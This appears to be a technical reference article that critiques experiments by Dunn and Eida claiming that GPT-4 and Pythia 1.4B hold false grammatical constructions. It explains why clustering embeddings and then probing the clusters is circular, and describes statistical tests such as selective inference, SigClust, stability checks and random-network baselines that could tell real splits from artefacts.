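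They also tried other wordings, including one that told GPT-4 it was a linguist analysing grammar and that a construction links form and meaning. The results did not differ significantly. This was a reasonable check on whether the original prompt was too vague about the kind of analysis required, but defining the task as linguistic does not remove the requirement for three sentences. The consistency score is also so insensitive that it would hardly have changed even if the sorting had.

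Models often fail to challenge a false assumption in a question. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and wrote five queries for each, ranging in strength from a neutral question about the claim to a demand for a text supporting it with citations. Models that reason before answering left between 26% and 42% of the false claims unchallenged on average, and between 37% and 70% at the strongest level. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points. The sorting prompt resembles the stronger levels because it presupposes that the construction exists and specifies the form of the answer.

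In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), models answered Reddit users' questions with false premises as fluently as questions with sound ones. Asking directly about the premise helped only a little. One small model gave sound premises an average soundness score of 0.93 and false ones 0.84. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) is closer to the case of an invented construction because it gave models made-up Persian idioms and proverbs. Most models rejected almost all of them when asked whether the expression was real, but made many more mistakes when asked whether it was fake.

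None of these studies used a sorting task, but they make it unsurprising that GPT-4 returned three sentences almost every time, so the fact that it rarely refused is poor evidence that it recognised a construction. The work on idioms also suggests a simple test, asking the model whether the Reverted Focus construction exists before asking it to find examples.

### Do a model's answers reveal its grammar?

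Even if GPT-4 sorted the sentences consistently and by some grammatical property, it might not use the same distinction when reading or writing ordinary text. Dunn and Eida treat sorting as a test of explicit linguistic knowledge, which requires knowing some linguistics as well as the language, and they note that many native speakers would struggle with such tasks.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways to test a model's knowledge of a language. In a direct test of verb agreement, the researcher gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. In a metalinguistic test, which uses a question about language, the researcher quotes the words in a prompt and asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions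 perfectly would give the same probabilities in both tests.

Hu and Levy compared metalinguistic prompts with direct measurements of probability in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, and found that the two methods gave different results. The direct measurements were nearly always at least as accurate as the prompts, and the methods agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a metalinguistic question doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. The sorting experiment needs the opposite inference, that a model's answer shows the distinction exists inside the model.

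In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences in a pair, and also asked the model about the pair with eight different prompts. Both methods were accurate, and models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when prompted. But the two methods' answers agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

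Song and colleagues then tested whether a model has any special access to its own knowledge. A model's answers will partly match its own probabilities because both are often correct, or because similar training produces similar habits. So the researchers checked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a near-identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. They did not, and the result was the same for strings of randomly chosen words, where there is no right answer to make the two methods agree. This null result comes from models without special training for the task, and the researchers acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently.

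Prompting looks better with newer models, at least for accuracy. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on 282 pairs of sentences that differed only in emphasis. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Every model gave the right sentence a higher probability more often than chance. When asked to choose between the two, small models did badly, but the largest Gemma model chose correctly in 95.3% of cases, well above its score from probabilities.

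Pasternak suspected that the probability method did worse because models rarely add emphasis unless asked. So he replaced the capitals, bold type and other markers of emphasis with random strings of symbols around the stressed word. Accuracy fell for both methods, but less for the forced choice, which now significantly beat probabilities in twelve comparisons, up from five. He thinks the two methods may test different and equally genuine parts of a model's knowledge, somewhat like comprehension and production in people.

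If Pasternak is right, a consistent sort should be taken seriously as a fact about how GPT-4 interprets sentences it is given, but it wouldn't be evidence about how GPT-4 writes. Pasternak's models also had a right answer to find, and there is no right way to sort six equally good passives. The accuracy of prompting on known distinctions is therefore only limited reason to trust it on a distinction that exists only in the model's answers. Outside researchers can't look for the split in GPT-4's internal states because the model is closed, and Dunn and Eida used a different model for their experiment on embeddings.

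### A better version of the experiment

Nobody seems to have published a rerun on a newer model since Dunn and Eida presented the work at a workshop in September 2025. GPT-4 is now old enough to justify a repeat, and a few design changes would make the result much easier to interpret.

Each pair of sentences should appear in several prompts. Twenty sentences make only 190 pairs, so 100 prompts would show each pair about eight times. The same coverage for all 100 sentences would take 2,640 prompts for each combination of name and clause type. Several batches of 20 would take fewer prompts, though a batch might contain too few examples of a rare pattern to reveal it. Some prompts should also be repeated word for word, since a model may give different answers to the same question.

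Each group of six sentences should appear in several orders, so that each sentence occupies every position equally often. Song and colleagues and Pasternak both did this for their two-way choices by running each pair in both orders. The same six sentences should also appear once with an example from each cluster, to see whether the model's choice reverses.

The prompt could ask which of the six sentences, if any, are instances of the same construction as the example, and let the model choose any number from none to all six. If the model usually chooses all six passives, it is treating them as one construction, as linguists do. Some control prompts should mix three passives with three double object sentences under an invented name, with a passive as the example. A model that can't pick out the passives there either doesn't understand the task or isn't sorting by clause type.

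A permutation test computes the chance level from the data, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how often pairs repeat or how big the clusters are. The researcher keeps the six sentences in each prompt and the number of sentences the model picked, but picks the sentences at random and recalculates the score. For the cluster score, this includes running k-means again on the random picks. After 999 rounds, the researcher compares the real score with the random ones. If it's higher than all 999, random picking would produce a score that high at most about one time in a thousand.

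A model that always picks short sentences would easily pass this test, since its picks are far from random. The researcher would also compare the real clusters with the best division by length, source text or topic. To check the claim about names, the researcher could form the clusters from the answers under three of the names and see whether they predict the answers under the other two. A candidate split that passed these checks would be a stable habit in how the model answers such prompts, and would then be worth asking speakers about.

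## Clustering sentence representations and testing the clusters

In their second experiment, Dunn and Eida took embeddings of the same 500 sentences from Pythia 1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used k-means to split each of the five sets in two, then tested whether a classifier could learn the split. Its F-scores were between 0.93 and 0.99, higher than on the real constructions. But this design can produce scores that high even when the model has no extra category.

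### How the experiment worked

Pythia 1.4B processes text in 24 layers, and each layer produces an embedding of 2,048 numbers for every word or piece of a word. Dunn and Eida averaged the embeddings from the last two layers over all the words in a sentence. This gave them one list of 2,048 numbers per sentence, which they call a direct embedding.

A direct embedding reflects a sentence's vocabulary and topic as well as its grammar. To reduce that influence, they made a second version by shuffling the words of each sentence at random and subtracting the embedding of the result:

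grammar-focused embedding = embedding of the sentence − embedding of its shuffled words

They might have subtracted the embedding of "hotel a Syria just in they built" from the embedding of "They just built a hotel in Syria". Both strings contain the same words, so the subtraction should remove most of the information about vocabulary. Much of the grammatical information should remain, because English grammar depends heavily on word order.

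They first checked that these embeddings could separate constructions that linguists recognise, comparing two at a time, such as passives and double object clauses. They used logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label according to whether the total is above a cutoff. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, in which the classifier learns from four fifths of the sentences and labels the remaining fifth, repeating until every sentence has been held out once.

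Dunn and Eida then looked for false constructions. They used k-means to split each set of 100 sentences into two clusters and trained the same kind of classifier to tell the clusters apart. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) describes the best-known way of running k-means, Lloyd's algorithm. The algorithm picks two of the sentences at random as starting centres and assigns every sentence to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its cluster and reassigns the sentences, repeating both steps until no sentence changes cluster.

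| Clause type | Real constructions, direct | Real constructions, grammar-focused | Two clusters, direct | Two clusters, grammar-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intransitive | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Transitive with noun phrase | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Transitive with clause | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Passive | 0.91 | 0.85 | none | 0.99 |
| Double object | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

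The passives have no score for direct embeddings because, according to Dunn and Eida, the clustering formed a single group.

### The sentences in the clusters

A high score could also mean that the model had found a real construction that linguists had missed. To check, Dunn and Eida compared sentences from the two clusters that share a verb. These are their pairs for the two transitive sets, with some of the longer sentences cut short:

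| Verb | One cluster | The other cluster |
|---|---|---|
| change | "You can change the color of a control" | "You change the layout by moving the fields to predefined drop areas" |
| buy | "In March 1613 he bought a gatehouse" | "He bought a postcard of brilliant blue sea and dazzling white ruins" |
| cause | "His willful nature caused trouble throughout his life" | "They can cause property damage, create a mess" |
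| realize | "I realize that some were not signed by the artist" | "Nor did she realize that he wrote popular literature" |
| know | "We all know that John Kerry served in Vietnam" | "We all know that the market share of the railways has declined" |
| believe | "I believe he must have waited among the gorse bushes" | "you can believe I spent quite a bit more time standing around" |

Dunn and Eida found no grammatical distinction between the clusters. In the printed examples, "Nor did she realize" has the inverted word order that follows a negative word, and "you can believe" is an emphatic phrase rather than a report of what somebody believes, but neither difference runs through the whole cluster. It's also hard to see what "He bought a postcard" shares with "They can cause property damage" but not with "he bought a gatehouse".

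They concluded that the model had hallucinated these constructions, and that any linguist who had proposed one of the divisions would have seen it confirmed. They also noted that the hallucinated constructions showed up more clearly than the true ones.

### Why the cluster scores are high by construction

The labels for the real constructions, such as the passive, came from grammatical annotation and linguists' judgement, independently of Pythia's embeddings. An F-score of 0.91 for passives therefore shows that the embeddings carry information that matches those labels.

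K-means assigned each sentence a cluster label based on the 2,048 numbers in its embedding. The classifier's task was then to predict that label from those same numbers.

The two methods even use the same kind of rule. If *x* is a sentence's embedding and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the final centres, k-means puts the sentence in the first cluster when

‖*x* − *m*₁‖² < ‖*x* − *m*₂‖²

which simplifies to

2*x* · (*m*₁ − *m*₂) > ‖*m*₁‖² − ‖*m*₂‖²

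The left side is a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, and the right side is a fixed cutoff. Logistic regression fits a set of weights and a cutoff, so it's not surprising that it does better on the clusters than on passives and double object clauses, which aren't defined by a weighted sum of Pythia's activity.

K-means also never reports that there is nothing to find. Its centres are what *Principal Graphs and Manifolds* (2008) calls principal points, the *k* points that summarise a dataset with the smallest average squared error. Any dataset with at least two different points has a best two-point summary, including one with no groups in it. (Lloyd's algorithm may stop at a summary that is slightly worse than the best.)

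Statisticians call this double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the subject, uses the term for choosing a question and answering it with the same data. Here the question is whether these two groups differ, and the same embeddings were used to form the groups and to test for a difference.

### One population cut in half

The problem is easiest to see with one number per sentence instead of 2,048. If we draw 100 points from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they all come from one population, and most lie near the middle. K-means with two clusters would split them roughly at the mean.

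The average of the upper half of a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the two halves average about +0.80 and −0.80. Within each half, the standard deviation is √(1 − 2/π), or about 0.60. With 50 points in each half, an ordinary t-test for a difference between two averages gives

*t* = (0.80 + 0.80) / (0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

Researchers usually count a value of about 2 as significant. With samples of this size, a value of 13 would come up by chance less than once in a billion billion tests if somebody had chosen the groups without looking at the points. But the cut puts every point in one half above every point in the other, so the test was certain to find a difference.

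A classifier does just as well. Suppose it trains on 80 of the points and puts its boundary halfway between the highest "lower" point and the lowest "upper" point of those 80. That boundary will be very close to the original cut, and the classifier will mislabel only held-out points that fall between the boundary and the cut. Over all five rounds, it should label about 99 of the 100 points correctly. If the labels had been assigned by coin toss, it would get about half of them right.

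Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) ran a very similar simulation in *Post-clustering difference testing*. They drew 200 points from one normal distribution, divided them in two with a different clustering algorithm, applied a t-test and repeated this 2,000 times. The data contained no real groups, so a valid test would have given p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but theirs were much too small. As they put it, the clustering "artificially enforces the differences" that the test then finds.

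### Why cross-validation does not help

Cross-validation prevents a different mistake, which is treating accuracy on the training sentences as evidence that the classifier has learned a general rule. With 2,048 weights and 80 training sentences, logistic regression can separate the training sentences perfectly even if their labels are random. Accuracy on the held-out sentences shows whether the rule it learned applies beyond the training set.

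In the cluster experiment the rule does generalize, because k-means applied it to all 100 sentences. In the one-number example, a held-out point at 1.2 is labelled "upper" because it is above the mean. The classifier has learned to cut near the mean, so it also predicts "upper". This shows that the classifier recovered the cut, but not that there was any reason to cut there.

Dunn and Eida clustered each full set before they divided it for cross-validation, so the held-out sentences helped determine the clusters. Leaving those sentences out of the clustering would not have solved the problem. Chen and Witten simulated data with no groups, ran k-means on a training set only, and labelled each point in a separate test set by its three nearest neighbours in the training set. They then tested for differences between the groups using only the test points, and still got far too many significant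 results, because each test point's label depended on its own position. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found the same with another clustering method.

*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that the unadjusted test also fails to keep false positives at the intended rate when clusters, including k-means clusters, are formed from a neural network's internal features. That paper and the two above develop valid tests, which account for the fact that the same data were used to form the groups.

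### From one number to 2,048

The score depends on how the variation among points is spread across directions. The one-number example has only one direction, but an embedding has thousands, so a cloud of 100 points in 2,048 dimensions won't necessarily score 0.99. The calculations that follow are original to this reference.

Suppose the 100 embeddings come from one population that varies equally and independently in all 2,048 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Divide them at random into two groups of 50. The average squared distance from a sentence to each centre is then

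- own group's centre: 2,048 × (1 − 1/50) ≈ 2,007
- other group's centre: 2,048 × (1 + 1/50) ≈ 2,089

The sentence is closer to its own centre only because it is one of the 50 sentences that make up that centre. This is enough for k-means to leave almost any even split unchanged. But a sentence that was not used to compute either centre would be equally far from both, so a classifier not trained on it could only guess its group. Real k-means starts from two of the sentences rather than a random split, which makes its groups a little more predictable. With groups of similar size, though, the classifier would still do only slightly better than guessing, far below 0.93.

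The outcome changes when a few directions account for much of the variance. A random split of 100 points accounts for only about 1% of the total variance, while cutting a normal distribution at its mean accounts for 64% of the variance along that direction. Once a single direction holds more than a few per cent of the total, k-means can usually do better by cutting across it than by splitting the points at random. As that direction's share grows, the sentences behave more like points on a line. *An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2025) uses a simplified method for two clusters that finds the direction in which the data vary most and divides the points by which side of the average they are on.

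Whether a few directions dominate these particular embeddings is unclear. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, measured the share of variance in the single largest direction,

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … )

where each σ² is proportional to the variance along one direction. In the models of Pythia's type that they examined, including the larger Pythia 2.8B, this share was highest in the middle layers. Dunn and Eida used the last two. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, report that the large Pythia models are unusual in having embeddings spread evenly around the origin, and trace this to the final normalisation step.

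Evidence from other models suggests the opposite, but it applies less directly. According to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), a few "rogue dimensions" dominate comparisons between word embeddings, especially in the final layers. In two layers of the model XLNet, one dimension out of hundreds contributed more than 99% of the expected similarity between two random words. But that study measured similarity by the angle between embeddings, which is sensitive to a dimension with a large average value. K-means uses distances, which are unaffected by a value that is equally large for every sentence.

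None of these studies measured averages over whole sentences, and averaging can create new differences. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest number in a Pythia 1.4B embedding can be 2,350 times the median. These spikes often occur on the first word of the input and are nearly the same whatever the text is. Suppose the first word always has a spike of 300 and the other words have almost nothing in that dimension. The average is then about 30 for a sentence of 10 words and about 15 for one of 20, so k-means could easily divide the sentences by length.

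This may not have happened in the experiment, because the spikes are much smaller in the last one or two layers. Anyone with the 500 embeddings could check by calculating how much of the variance the top few directions account for and whether those directions correlate with sentence length.

A fair baseline for the published scores is therefore random data from a single population that varies as much as the real embeddings do, in the same directions. A score of 0.99 would look remarkable next to random data with equal variance in every direction, which would score low, but unremarkable next to random data dominated by one direction, which would score high.

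### The missing passive score

The result for passives is missing presumably because one cluster contained nearly all the sentences, leaving too few in the other to train and test a classifier. K-means can't put 100 different points into a literal "single group" when asked for two, because each starting centre is one of the points and the point furthest out on each side always stays with its own centre. One or two passives with very unusual embeddings would be enough to cause such an uneven split. An extremely short sentence could have such an embedding if the averages contain spikes like those described above.

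Less extreme versions of this would affect the other scores. A classifier that puts every sentence in the larger cluster has perfect recall for that cluster, and its precision is the cluster's share of the sentences, *s*. Its F-score is then

F = 2*s* / (1 + *s*)

A classifier that assigns every sentence to the larger cluster gets an F-score for that cluster of 0.93 if it has 87 of the 100 sentences, and 0.99 if it has 98. If the clusters were that uneven and the published F-scores were for the larger one, a classifier that had learned nothing could match the whole range of those scores. Dunn and Eida report neither the sizes of the clusters nor how they combined the scores for the two groups. The clusters may well have been nearly equal, in which case this problem disappears but the circularity remains.

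### What follows for the paper's two claims

Dunn and Eida argue that probing experiments can confirm a false hypothesis, and that the model has learned constructions people don't know. The circularity affects these two claims very differently.

The probing experiments were meant to show that a linguist with a mistaken idea could get an excellent score from a classifier, and they produced excellent scores for divisions that no linguist accepts. The argument is stronger if a single population with no groups in it can produce the same result, because a high score could then seem to confirm a category that neither speakers nor the model have.

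The experiment gives a good reason to distrust a high score on its own, but it doesn't show that linguists could have confirmed whatever analysis they liked. Linguists don't normally get their hypotheses by clustering embeddings, and a division made without looking at the embeddings has no built-in advantage. If someone assigned the 100 passives to two constructions by tossing a coin, a cross-validated classifier would score about 0.5 and the hypothesis would fail. A false hypothesis could still pass if it happened to follow a direction in which the embeddings vary a lot. This could easily happen if, for example, the examples of a supposed construction came mostly from software manuals and the comparison sentences from novels.

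The scores neither show nor rule out that the model has learned extra constructions. A model with a hidden category of passives would probably produce a high score, but so could a model whose passives vary smoothly from short to long or from formal to casual. At most, a high score supports the claim that the model distinguishes the sentences in the weakest of the three senses, which is that a probe can decode the split. Even then, the split came from k-means, which makes splits that are easy to decode.

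Dunn and Eida come close to acknowledging this when they introduce k-means as "a simple approach of creating a false distinction". Who created the distinction matters for the claim about learning, because a distinction that the researchers created with k-means is not yet one that Pythia learned. It doesn't matter for the argument about probing, which requires only that the distinction be false and that the test confirm it.

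We can't learn anything from the number of clusters either. K-means produces however many clusters the user specifies, and Dunn and Eida specified two for each set. They could be right that models may hold a "potentially vast store" of incorrect constructions, but we can't use this experiment to estimate its size.

### Possible replies

Besides calculating scores, Dunn and Eida examined the clusters and found no grammatical difference between them. If linguists can't see a difference, that is some evidence that speakers don't draw the distinction, but it is no evidence that the model does, because linguists would also find no difference if ordinary passives were divided arbitrarily.

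The clusters remained just as easy to recover after the shuffled sentences were subtracted, which they could also cite as evidence. But they ran k-means again on the grammar-focused embeddings, so the labels once more came from the numbers that the classifier read. In the table, scores on the real constructions fell by 0.05 to 0.09 when the embeddings changed, because the labels stayed the same and some of the information about them was gone. Scores on the clusters hardly changed, and one rose. Removing information need not lower these scores, because the labels are recalculated from the numbers that remain.

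The subtraction is also a rough way to isolate grammar. It would work perfectly if an embedding were the sum of a part for vocabulary and a part for word order. But in Pythia, each word's embedding depends on the words before it, so the embedding of "hotel" after "built a" differs from its embedding at the start of a scrambled string because of both vocabulary and order. A shuffled sentence also has its own word order, so subtracting its embedding adds random variation, which averaging over many shuffles would reduce. If the direct and grammar-focused embeddings grouped the same sentences together, vocabulary alone would be a less likely explanation for the split, but Dunn and Eida don't report this comparison. The score of 0.94 they quote for their transitive examples is for direct embeddings, so those examples probably come from clusters made without the shuffle control.

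The clusters are reasonable candidate splits, because k-means didn't choose its cut at random. If the transitive sentences vary most in a certain direction, that is a fact about how Pythia represents them, and it might be worth investigating. But sentences can vary a lot in one direction without dividing into two kinds. Passive sentences vary a lot in length, for example, and nobody would say that English has a short passive and a long passive because half of them are shorter than average.

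Dunn and Eida say they checked only one such property, length, and their footnote on it gives no figures. For each of the nine clusterings they tested, they could report how well a classifier predicts a sentence's cluster from its number of words, and then how much the prediction improves when the input also includes which text the sentence came from.

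## How to tell a real split from one the method created

K-means will divide any set of sentences in two, so a candidate split has to pass tests that an arbitrary division would fail. The easiest tests to run reuse embeddings the researcher already has. The most demanding ones repeat the analysis on dozens of other networks, so it makes sense to save them for splits that pass the others.

### A significance test that allows for the clustering

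Gao and colleagues drew 100 points with two features each from a single normal distribution, so there were no true groups. They divided the points into three clusters using hierarchical clustering, which starts with every point on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. Then they used an ordinary significance test to check whether two of the clusters had different averages. Over 2,000 repetitions, the p-values were far too small. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, report that an ordinary test found a nonexistent difference in 85% to 100% of their simulated data sets.

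A researcher could split every embedding into two independent parts, cluster the sentences using one part, and test the clusters on the other. For normally distributed data, this requires knowing the covariance, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Clustering half of the sentences and testing the other half doesn't help, because each held-out sentence still gets its label from its own embedding.

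Gao and colleagues keep all the data and change the comparison. Suppose the two clusters have the same true average. Their p-value is the probability that the observed averages would be at least this far apart, counting only data sets in which the algorithm finds these same two clusters:

*p* = P(φ ≥ *d* | φ ∈ *S*)

- *d* is the observed distance between the two cluster averages.
- φ is the distance that chance would produce between groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ fixed in advance. It equals σ√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) times a chi-distributed variable with *q* degrees of freedom, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and *q* is the number of features.
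- *S* is the set of distances at which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters.

To find *S*, they slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their averages, without changing the shape of either, and work out at which distances the clustering changes. In one of their examples, *d* is 4 and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The p-value therefore compares 4 only with those distances, while an ordinary test compares it with all distances from 0 up.

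The correction makes an enormous difference to the earlier example of 100 points from one normal distribution, cut in half at the mean. (This calculation is original to this reference.) The averages of the halves are 1.6 apart. With σ = 1, the difference between two groups of 50 fixed in advance would have a standard deviation of only 0.2, so an ordinary test gives a p-value of about 10<sup>−15</sup>. But suppose the point nearest the cut is 0.01 away from it. Each half can move inwards by only 0.01 before that point changes cluster, so *S* starts at 1.58 and

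*p* = P(φ ≥ 1.60) / P(φ ≥ 1.58) ≈ 0.45

Chen and Witten adapted the test to k-means. Their version counts only data sets in which every point gets the same assignment as in the original data at every step of Lloyd's algorithm, not just at the end. A computer can then find *S* exactly by solving a list of quadratic inequalities, but the extra condition makes real groups harder to detect.

Both versions have given sensible results on real data. Gao and colleagues clustered 600 memory T cells, which are all one type as far as anyone knows, into three groups. The ordinary p-values were below 10<sup>−307</sup>, while their method gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When the sample contained three cell types, all the p-values from their method were below 10<sup>−27</sup>.

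A real split can still have a large p-value. In data on penguins' bills and flippers, the test missed three of the five differences between clusters of different species, because the observed distances were close to the edge of *S*. A small p-value can also result from variation within one kind of thing. Chen and Witten divided 1,500 images of handwritten zeros into six clusters, and in most pairs with small p-values the two clusters looked quite different, evidently because people write zeros in different ways. A difference between long and short passives could pass the test in the same way.

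### How well sentence embeddings fit the assumptions

The formula assumes that the points are independent and that the noise is normal, with a known σ that is the same in every direction, although both tests have versions for an uneven but known covariance. In practice, researchers have to estimate the noise. Overestimating it makes the test too conservative, and underestimating it leads to false discoveries.

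Dunn and Eida's embeddings have 2,048 features, so their covariance has about 2.1 million numbers, far too many to estimate from 100 sentences. Chen and Gao's test doesn't require estimating the covariance, but it needs more sentences than features. With 100 sentences in two clusters, it would work only with fewer than 99 features. A researcher would first have to reduce the embeddings, for example to the 20 directions in which the embeddings of a separate collection of sentences vary most.

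The other assumptions are doubtful too. Sentences from the same text share a topic and a style, so they aren't independent. An average over five words also varies more than an average over thirty, so a mixture of short and long sentences has more extreme values than a normal distribution, even if it contains no groups.

It is unclear what counts as noise, because Pythia produces the same embedding every time it processes a given sentence. The only randomness is in which sentences the researcher collected. The test therefore checks whether the embeddings of the passives look like a sample from one normal population. They may not be normally distributed even if there is no real split, so the test is better at exposing weak splits than at confirming strong ones.

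### Simulated data with no groups

The next test is to simulate embeddings that vary as much as the real ones in the same directions, but come from a single population. A method called SigClust, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, does this in four steps:

1. Divide the real embeddings in two with k-means and calculate the cluster index. *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019) defines it as the squared distances from each point to its own cluster's centre, added up and divided by the same total for distances to the overall average. A low index means tight, well-separated clusters.
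2. Estimate the covariance and draw a new data set of the same size from one normal distribution with that covariance.
3. Run k-means on the simulated data and calculate its cluster index. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of simulated data sets with a lower index than the real one.

With one feature, a normal population has an index of about 0.36. Two equal groups whose averages are six standard deviations apart have an index of about 0.10, so the test would easily distinguish them from a single population. Training a classifier on the clusters in each simulated data set also gives a baseline for the F-scores.

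The covariance is again the weak point. According to *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015), the simulation needs only the variance along each main direction, because rotating the data doesn't change the cluster index. That leaves far fewer numbers to estimate, but the estimates can still be wrong. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (Marron, 2013) shows that SigClust's original estimates severely inflate the number of false positives when a single direction has a huge variance, and offers a correction. Embeddings with large spikes in a few dimensions could easily have this problem. Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions first, as in a variant described in *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023).

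SigClust can also miss a split between a few outliers and everything else, and *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) gives an example. This matters for the passives, because clustering their direct embeddings apparently put nearly all the sentences in one cluster.

The test can also reject a single population because it isn't normal. If one feature is spread evenly across a range, there are no groups, but splitting the range in the middle gives an index of 0.25. With 100 points, that is usually far enough below 0.36 for the test to reject. A set of passives with equal numbers of sentences at every length could produce this result.

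As a complementary test, Hivert and colleagues suggest checking whether a feature's distribution has more than one peak. An even spread has no separate peaks, and neither does a smooth continuum from casual to formal. Two kinds of sentence with a gap between them would produce two peaks. Kinds that overlap a lot might still produce only one, so this test can miss real differences.

### Stability

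A split that depends on a few odd sentences or an unlucky starting point should change when the researcher repeats the clustering. There are several ways to do this:

- **New starting points for k-means.** This checks only whether the algorithm settles on one answer for these sentences.
- **New sentences.** The researcher clusters two separate samples of passives, then uses both sets of centres to label a third sample and counts how often the labels agree. (Cluster 1 in one sample may correspond to cluster 2 in the other, so the labels have to be matched first.)
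- **Other layers.** Agreement between neighbouring layers means little, because each layer of a model like Pythia adds to the output of the one before it and leaves much of it unchanged.
- **Other copies of the model, trained from different random starting weights.** A split that appears in only one copy may be an accident of training. It could still be a distinction that this copy draws.

A stable split may still be false, though an unstable one is hardly worth pursuing. If k-means splits each of two 100-point samples from the same normal distribution into two clusters, the two splits give the same label to about 92% of new points, by my calculation, even though the distribution has no groups. This happens because k-means repeatedly cuts near the middle of a population that varies mostly in one direction.

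The same caution applies to the stable sorting that Dunn and Eida reported for GPT-4. To count as evidence, the agreement between samples should at least be higher than it is between simulated samples from one population.

### Random labels for the probe

A probe can also score well because it is powerful enough to memorise. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that every "cat" had the same label, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. High accuracy with low selectivity is weak evidence of what the model represents.

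For sentences, a similar control would assign a random label to each main verb, so that all the "believe" sentences share a label, as do all the "realize" sentences. If the probe predicts these labels as well as it predicts the clusters, it can reproduce the split using only the vocabulary information in the embeddings.

A simpler control is to shuffle the cluster labels among the sentences. If the probe then does better than chance on held-out sentences, something is wrong with the cross-validation. But a probe trained on k-means clusters will easily beat one trained on shuffled labels whenever a few directions dominate the embeddings. The shuffle becomes a fair test when the labels are assigned without using the embeddings. For instance, a linguist might look at the clusters, guess that one contains mostly passives about unwanted events, and label new sentences by that rule without seeing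 their embeddings.

### The same analysis on a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on networks known to lack the mechanism in question. In its easy case, a simple probe on a version of BERT with random weights could partly predict whether a film review was positive. Its harder case compares real BERT with 100 copies that have random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies.

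If a trained model doesn't beat random networks, the result need not come from training, but the model may still have the distinction. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already available from the embeddings of individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

A third experiment used Pythia 160M, a small relative of the model that Dunn and Eida clustered. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location, and the figure fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the last layer the difference was far too large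 to be chance.

The paper compares networks with a p-value that is easy to calculate. If *B* is the number of random networks,

*p* = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just under 0.05, and 100 can give one just under 0.01.

Different null models answer different questions about a candidate split:

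| Null model | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Do the embeddings contain any information about these labels? |
| Entire network random | Does the result depend on anything the model learned? |
| Trained word embeddings, random layers | Is the split already available from the vocabulary? |
| One block of layers random | Do these particular layers contribute to the split? |
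| Partly trained network | When does the split appear during training? |
| Embeddings rotated at random | Does the result depend on individual dimensions? |

The last of these, rotation, is useless for k-means. It leaves every distance between sentences unchanged, so k-means returns the same clusters when it starts from the same sentences. Rotation would matter for a claim that one particular neuron encodes the split.

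For Dunn and Eida's experiment, the researcher should rerun both the clustering and the classifier on each random network. If the random networks' clusters are just as easy to recover, the high F-scores don't depend on training. The researcher can also test whether a classifier can predict the trained network's clusters from a random network's embeddings. If it can, the words or the length of the sentence are enough to produce the split. If it does worse than a classifier on the trained network, that proves little, because the labels came from the trained network.

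The paper also distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail, and each has a counterpart here:

- **Estimation error.** A different 100 passives would give different clusters, or the researcher tried many splits and reported the best.
- **Misspecification.** Two groups are a poor description of embeddings that really form a continuum.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible splits fit equally well. If the passives vary as much by formality as by length, k-means could cut across either.
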